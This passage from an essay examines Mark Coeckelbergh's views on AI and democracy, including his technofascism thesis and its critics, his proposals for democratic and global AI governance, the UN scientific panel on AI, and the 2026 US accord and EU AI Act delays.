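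His other example is less convincing. In December 2023 a small group of negotiators settled crucial parts of the AI Act behind closed doors, and citizens could neither take part nor contest the result. But the negotiators represented an elected parliament and national governments, and voters can dismiss both. Coeckelbergh wants more because he sympathises with the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that taking part in government is valuable in itself and a citizen's duty. Someone who thinks citizens need only elect their representatives will see a much smaller democratic deficit. The OpenAI example doesn't depend on republicanism, because nobody outside the company elected its board.

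Coeckelbergh wants a democratic framework to limit what experts decide about AI. The usual objection is that AI is too complicated for the public. He agrees that experts are necessary, and gives the example of software that looks for disease in medical scans, which nobody could govern sensibly without doctors and engineers.

An invented example shows where the limit of experts' authority might be. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer. At one setting the software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 300 healthy people. At a more sensitive setting it finds 96 and wrongly flags 900. Experts can measure these results, but a radiologist has no special authority to say whether finding six more cancers is worth frightening 600 more people and the cost of their follow-up tests, because that is a question about what matters.

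In practice, facts and values are not so easy to separate. Someone chose to count missed cancers and false alarms but not, say, waiting times. With the most advanced AI models, the people who know most about the risks often work for the companies that build them. Juries are a partial answer, since jurors with no training in ballistics hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict. But a jury has weeks to consider one case, and the public can't do that for every decision about AI. Most decisions will therefore stay with officials, and the dispute is over which ones should not.

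Coeckelbergh has faced this problem as an expert himself. Since February 2026 he has sat on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he compares to the climate panel. He told Hulstaert that the panel writes no laws and only supplies knowledge for policy. Yet its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which was a political decision made before the experts began their work. He has criticised this restriction internally.

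### Technofascism

In January 2026 Coeckelbergh gave the combination of private power, state power and weak democracy a much harsher name, technofascism. In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that digital technologies have brought mechanisms of control, forms of organisation and ideological patterns that bear "striking resemblances" to historical fascism, and that this coincides with the spread of fascist ideologies, populism and authoritarianism in the West. He calls on people to resist.

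He told Hulstaert what parallels he sees. Companies now watch and steer people as well as states do. Social media stir up hostility between "us" and "them", and propaganda reaches its targets more precisely and less visibly than a broadcast could. People hand decisions to AI systems, which gain an authority that bureaucracies used to have and pose the danger Arendt saw in officials who don't think. Political power and big tech have become entangled, and companies like Palantir add a new militarism. He also pointed to American immigration enforcement, where AI increasingly supports the authorities with little transparency. He does not believe technofascism has fully arrived, but he says the tendencies are plain to see.

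Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, sells surveillance software. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point manifesto on X, taken from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. It had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and its subjects ranged from bringing back the military draft to Silicon Valley's moral duty to help defend the United States. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Palantir's social media manifesto is a blueprint for technofascism*, was one of several critics to use the word "technofascism", as DW's *Palantir* (2026) reported. According to the summary above his article, Palantir demands "the end of pluralism". The Daily Sabah describes the company's position more mildly, as a warning against weak pluralism. Many conservatives think their societies have become too vague about what they stand for, but do not want to end the freedom to disagree. Still, nationalist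 and militarist opinions matter more when they come from a company that sells surveillance tools to governments.

Stricter definitions of fascism make the label harder to defend. Christian Fuchs, a media theorist who follows Marx more closely than Coeckelbergh does, collects several in *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (2026). Stanley Payne defines fascism as revolutionary nationalism that aims at national rebirth. Robert Paxton requires a mass party of nationalist militants that abandons democratic liberties and pursues its goals through "redemptive violence". Fuchs thinks such definitions neglect capitalism, and he makes terror essential. On his account, fascists organise and glorify violence and seek a society built on persecuting and exterminating their enemies. He holds that authoritarians also want strong leaders, nationalism, enemies and soldierly men, but use violence only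 as a means to an end.

Profiling, targeted propaganda and reliance on machines don't meet any of these definitions. Palantir's manifesto is nationalist, but there is no mass party behind it. Immigration enforcement involves force, but many democratic states use force at their borders. By Fuchs's standard, most of what Coeckelbergh describes is authoritarianism with better technology. Fuchs would not find this very reassuring, since he calls the boundary between authoritarian digital capitalism and digital fascism "porous".

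Anton Shekhovtsov, a political scientist who studies the far right, rejects the word "fascism" for big tech because he thinks it weakens resistance. In *Worse than Fascism* (2026), he prefers "techno-oligarchy". Fascists glorify the nation and build an all-powerful state, while tech oligarchs reject social responsibility and strip the state of everything but its power to coerce. The oligarchs also treat anyone who tries to oversee them as an enemy, whereas fascists persecute people for what they are. His worry about resistance is sensible, because people watching for book burnings may overlook a ranking algorithm that hides a newspaper.

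But Palantir fits Shekhovtsov's description badly, since Karp wants conscription and technology that serves the nation. Thiel doesn't fit either description well, since González calls him a libertarian but also credits him with inspiring American technological nationalism. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's book *AI and the New Fascism* has prompted a similar dispute. In *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, Kremers (2026) objects that Mühlhoff (2025) lumps together cyberlibertarians, who want the state off the internet, and neoreactionaries, who want to replace democracy with something like a chief executive. Kremers argues that this leaves unexplained why the tech elite is moving to the right. The same objection could be made to Coeckelbergh's label.

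Surveillance, propaganda and designated enemies also can't show that something is fascist, since Stalin's Soviet Union had them and democracies at war have had a good deal of all three. The best defence of the label is that it works as an early warning, because anyone who waits until every item on Paxton's list is present will recognise fascism only after it has won. But this defence requires some reason to think that the present tendencies lead to fascism. Coeckelbergh, who rejects technological determinism, claims only that AI can strengthen authoritarian tendencies on a scale that was impossible before, which is much easier to support.

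Technofascism, he told Hulstaert, needs no open coercion, because pleasure, convenience and automation discipline people while they feel that they are choosing for themselves. This is his most interesting idea, but also the one that fits the name least. He takes it from Herbert Marcuse, who argued in the 1960s that consumer capitalism creates false needs and dulls criticism. Fascist regimes did use pleasure, as when the Nazi leisure organisation Strength Through Joy offered workers cheap holidays, but the Nazis also had a secret police. Without the police, such control looks more like the consumer society that Marcuse criticised in democratic America. In its manifesto, Palantir scorns consumer gadgets and wants national service. This makes the name fit even worse, because it then has to cover both the endless feed and people who despise it.

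It is also hard to tell whether people are being steered or are choosing for themselves if both feel the same. One test is whether they would keep a habit once they understood how the product encouraged it and had an equally easy alternative. Without such a test, any contented user could be counted as evidence of domination. Coeckelbergh admits that he too struggles to resist handing tasks to AI, which suggests that knowing the theory offers little protection.

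Coeckelbergh says he uses the word "technofascism" rhetorically, to wake people up. This is a little awkward given his worry that language models will let the best rhetoric win, although announcing the rhetoric does allow readers to discount it. The word may also put off conservatives who distrust big tech as much as he does. Scholars have not agreed on what it means. Mämecke (2026), in *Technofascism*, a journal issue with the same title as Coeckelbergh's paper, examines both the force and the limits of the term. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, observes that people who use it often point to the racist and militarist opinions of particular billionaires, and asks whether a new pattern of capitalist power is emerging around big tech. His question is closer to Coeckelbergh's complaint about Altman, who could sell AI as a metered service without holding fascist opinions.

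## What should replace self-regulation by AI developers?

If the problem with big tech is that a few companies decide for everyone, other people need a way to decide instead. Coeckelbergh wants new institutions and a different kind of AI within democracies, and global governance above the level of states.

### Inside democracies

In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, Coeckelbergh (2024) calls for more democratic technologies, new political institutions and a renewal of education and culture. Borrowing Plato's comparison of a ruler to the steersman of a ship, he writes that people want to steer new technologies, but the technologies steer them. At worst, he argues, people are the rowers, "the engines and the fuel of the new digital economy", because they supply the data that make others rich.

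Coeckelbergh's most concrete institutional proposal is to bring politicians, leaders of technology companies and citizens together to talk, with professional mediators to help them understand one another. He described it in *"Why AI Undermines Democracy" by Mark Coeckelbergh* (2024), an interview with his university's magazine, Rudolphina. According to Ahn, in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World*, citizens would define the common good and experts would work out how to achieve it. Ahn wonders how the two roles would fit together, and Coeckelbergh accepts that this part needs more work. I agree, because people often can't say what they want until they know what is possible.

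Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which is not Coeckelbergh's example, gives an idea of what such a table needs. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence about abortion. They recommended changing the constitution, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had a definite question, politicians had promised to consider its answer, and voters made the final decision. In the Rudolphina interview, Coeckelbergh doesn't say who would choose the citizens or what would happen if the participants could not agree. Without rules about that, a company could attend the discussions and still release its model as planned.

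Coeckelbergh also wants developers to build democratic values into AI from the start, since regulation tends to come late. "Democratic AI" would inform citizens, include more of them and show them views other than their own. A chatbot might, for instance, moderate a debate or counter false claims. The aim is what he calls a common world, which people create together by taking part in it. Feeds that show each user different material undermine this because they turn public opinion into "a collection of private opinions".

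Some software already does part of this job. Polis, which organisers in Taiwan used for a public consultation about Uber in 2015, lets people vote on each other's short statements and shows which ones have support across opposing groups. For example, it might show that two groups who disagree about a taxi company agree about insuring its passengers. A chatbot that moderates the debate is riskier because it has to tone down some comments and correct some claims, and whoever runs it could bias the discussion without anyone noticing. Citizens would need some control over that operator too.

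The rest of the programme includes civic education, a stronger press and democratic oversight of big tech. Ahn reports that Coeckelbergh would rather regulate and redesign platforms like TikTok than ban them. Coeckelbergh also mentions cooperatives and public ownership of infrastructure but doesn't commit to either. Ahn generously thinks this leaves room for debate. But Coeckelbergh's complaint about Altman is partly about ownership, and a regulated private company, a cooperative and a state enterprise would distribute profits and power very differently.

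Pieper (2024), in *Book Review*, considers the forward-looking vision the book's greatest strength and calls its recommendations practical, but she would have liked case studies, data and policy analysis. Such detail matters more here than in most philosophy books because Coeckelbergh ends with an executive summary for policy makers, who need to know what to fund and what to forbid.

### European technology

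In 2026 Coeckelbergh also argued for an industrial policy. He told Hulstaert that regulation is not enough and that Europe must also develop technology itself. He thinks the European Commission invests too little in this. European AI that met high ethical standards could win trust and even set norms abroad, if it were good enough to be a credible alternative. He wants Europeans to start from their own political tradition, which trusts the state more than the American one does, and to get over their inferiority complex.

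A regulator can be firmer with a supplier it could replace. But European ownership is no substitute for democratic control, because a company in Paris can ignore the public as easily as one in San Francisco. The two aims may even conflict, since a company trying to catch up has good reason to ask for fewer rules, and a government that has spent billions on it has good reason to agree.

### The case for global governance

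In his 2024 paper on global governance, Coeckelbergh makes an argument that comes down to four steps:

1. AI's effects cross borders. They include job losses, manipulation, security problems and environmental damage.
2. As AI becomes more powerful, people have a moral responsibility to make sure that it benefits humanity as a whole and to deal with its risks.
3. National rules protect some people and leave out those who live elsewhere.
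4. So only global cooperation and governance can fully meet that responsibility.

The first step holds better for some effects of AI than for others. A chatbot released in California can reach teenagers in Nairobi the same day. But Detroit's use of face recognition on Robert Williams was mostly a local matter, and a local settlement changed the rules. The argument therefore supports global rules for some uses of AI but barely applies to others.

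One could also reply to the third step that companies sometimes follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, because a single product is cheaper to run. A user in Kenya may then benefit from a European law, but she had no part in making it and can't stop European politicians from repealing it. Such protection alone would not satisfy Coeckelbergh, because he appeals to inclusion as well as justice and equality.

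Other people base their case for global governance on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that life without a state would be "nasty, brutish, and short". They argue that countries with no authority above them would likewise race to develop AI and neglect safety and ethics. Coeckelbergh thinks his own argument works without this comparison. When he wrote, the EU, the United States and China were all making rules, so the situation was less bleak than the one Hobbes described, but these "islands of regulation" did nothing for people outside them.

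The race has since become harder to leave out of the argument, as President Trump has revoked the American order that Coeckelbergh cited and the EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The Hobbesian version also has a practical advantage over Coeckelbergh's argument that governments have a moral duty to cooperate. It gives even a selfish government a reason to cooperate, since that government may be better off if they all slow down together.

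Coeckelbergh's argument doesn't depend on AGI either, and he is right that bias and manipulation are reason enough for some global governance. But the kind of governance needed depends on the size of the danger. Common standards might be enough for biased hiring software. If one badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe anywhere, governments would need inspections and the power to stop a project, and a single country outside the agreement could make the agreement fail.

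### Would it be democratic?

Coeckelbergh considers four objections to global governance and takes most seriously the objection that it would be undemocratic. He replies that critics wrongly assume both that global governance means a world government and that a world government could not be democratic. Global governance can also take the form of councils and international agreements, which can include many kinds of participants. He concedes that the UN's earlier advisory body on AI was too selective and that working out a better arrangement will take much more research.

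This shows that democratic global governance is conceivable, but not what would make it democratic. The political scientists Erman and Furendal give a stricter test in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. Governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms, including in setting its goals. A global agency that reduced bias and spread the benefits of AI would still fall short if someone other than the people affected had set those goals.

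Erman and Furendal also distinguish influence from authorisation. Voters authorise the European Parliament directly and the European Commission indirectly, through their governments. Nobody has authorised Microsoft or OpenAI to decide for others. These companies have influence because they know the technology and have market power, but they represent only themselves when officials invite them to help write rules. They can support democracy by being more open about their decisions, but this gives them no right to decide for the public. Inviting more participants is therefore not enough to answer the objection. It also follows that the company leaders at Coeckelbergh's table should supply information but not vote.

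Including people on equal terms is even harder. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same single vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with 1.4 billion, and many governments that vote there never won a free election. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that who should have a say, and how, depends on why we value democracy. If we value it because it protects people from abuses of power, a global body that hears complaints might provide much of that protection. If taking part is valuable in itself, as Coeckelbergh believes, very little at the global level is likely to count as democratic.

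### Would states agree?

Coeckelbergh repeats his moral argument in reply to critics who say that states should not give up sovereignty. Other critics say that states never will, and he responds by pointing to aviation, nuclear technology and climate change, where states have made treaties and set up agencies.

Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both compared AI governance with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Coeckelbergh has doubts about this comparison. He asks whether AI poses a similar risk and whether nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need specific resources. He uses the example only to show that states can agree. But if they agreed partly because inspectors can track uranium, the example is weaker evidence that they could agree on software, which people can copy as a file. However, training the most advanced models takes huge numbers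 of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Climate change is an even worse precedent for him. The UN's climate panel has reported since 1990 and nearly every country has signed agreements, but annual emissions are far higher than they were then.

Coeckelbergh is least consistent when he answers the objection that countries have different values. He replies that human rights have been at least partly successful despite such differences, and that ethical frameworks for AI look "surprisingly similar". His examples include the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. Yet in his work on the democratic deficit he insists that people must argue politically about what the common good requires. Agreement among AI ethicists is agreement among experts, and often only about words. For example, two governments can both endorse privacy while one stores images of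 its citizens' faces and the other deletes them. When Hulstaert asked him in 2026 what ethical AI is, he said that we don't entirely know yet.

The two positions are compatible if the shared values are only a starting point. Most governments accept a right to privacy, but courts and parliaments still argue over what it forbids. Coeckelbergh warns against neo-colonialism and wants to include the Global South, so he would probably accept this reading. But then the list of shared values no longer answers the objection, because the serious disagreements are about how to apply them. He needs institutions that can settle these disagreements, which again raises the question of who has a say.

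Coeckelbergh answers the worry that regulation would slow innovation by saying that the industry itself asks for regulation. But companies may ask for weak rules to avoid strict ones, so their requests don't show that good rules would burden them little. A better reply would be that innovation is one good among several. For example, testing medicines delays some useful drugs, and most people accept the delay for the sake of safety.

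### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Coeckelbergh joined in February 2026, has much less power than the institutions he wants. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe the evidence to governments but not recommend policies. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of at most two days. The resolution also encourages the private sector to help pay for the panel, as long as the donations are public.

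The United States opposed even this panel. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a report by the UN's regional information centre, 117 countries voted to appoint the members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected to UN attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". This is close to the Hobbesian race that Coeckelbergh thought his argument did not need. The Inquirer quoted another statement, in which an American official refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies", although the panel has no authority over anyone.

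The vote partly supports both sides of the argument about realism. Most governments will back a common scientific body, but the government with the most influence over the leading American companies will not. In UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, an interview about his appointment, Coeckelbergh said binding rules were unlikely soon but important to prepare for. He expected the panel to focus more on science than on governance.

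The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central difficulty, as the United Nations (2026) summed it up, is that governments need evidence to govern AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Scientists can say how uncertain they are, but how long to wait is a political decision that the panel's mandate obliges it to leave to others. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio was blunter in remarks reported by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI and calling for an international and democratic approach. This is consistent with Coeckelbergh's views, but the two differ more about the danger. Bengio warns that AI might cause catastrophic harm on its own, while Coeckelbergh told UNRIC that he was more concerned about education, children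 and lonely people.

Coeckelbergh's main criticism of the panel is that its mandate excludes military AI. His 2024 paper lists military uses among the problems that global governance should address, and the same general-purpose model can help a teacher plan a lesson or an officer choose a target. However, the exclusion may have been necessary to get so many governments to agree, and diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum.

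### The rules of late 2026

Coeckelbergh published his main proposals before the latest American and European arrangements, but his standard is easy to apply to them. He judges rules by who writes them, who enforces them and what the people affected can do about them.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal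 standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies pay their auditors in finance too, but there the law requires the audit and investors can read the result. The accord gives the public no comparable rights, and a user who thinks an auditor has missed something cannot appeal to anyone. The accord does have the advantage of speed, since the companies agreed on dates within about two months and a law would probably have taken much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws.

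At the end of November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This could slow the race, which the accord does not try to do, but only the companies would be party to the agreement. The risk from machines more capable than people concerns everyone, and on Erman and Furendal's test, OpenAI and its competitors have no authority to decide how much of it to take.

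The EU's AI Act does much better on who decides, because an elected parliament and national governments passed it. Those institutions have since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is awkward for Coeckelbergh, who wants rules to be both strict and democratic. He could object that companies can spend far more on lobbying than citizens' groups, or that ordinary people had no real part in the decision, but leaving job applicants with less protection does not by itself make the delay undemocratic.
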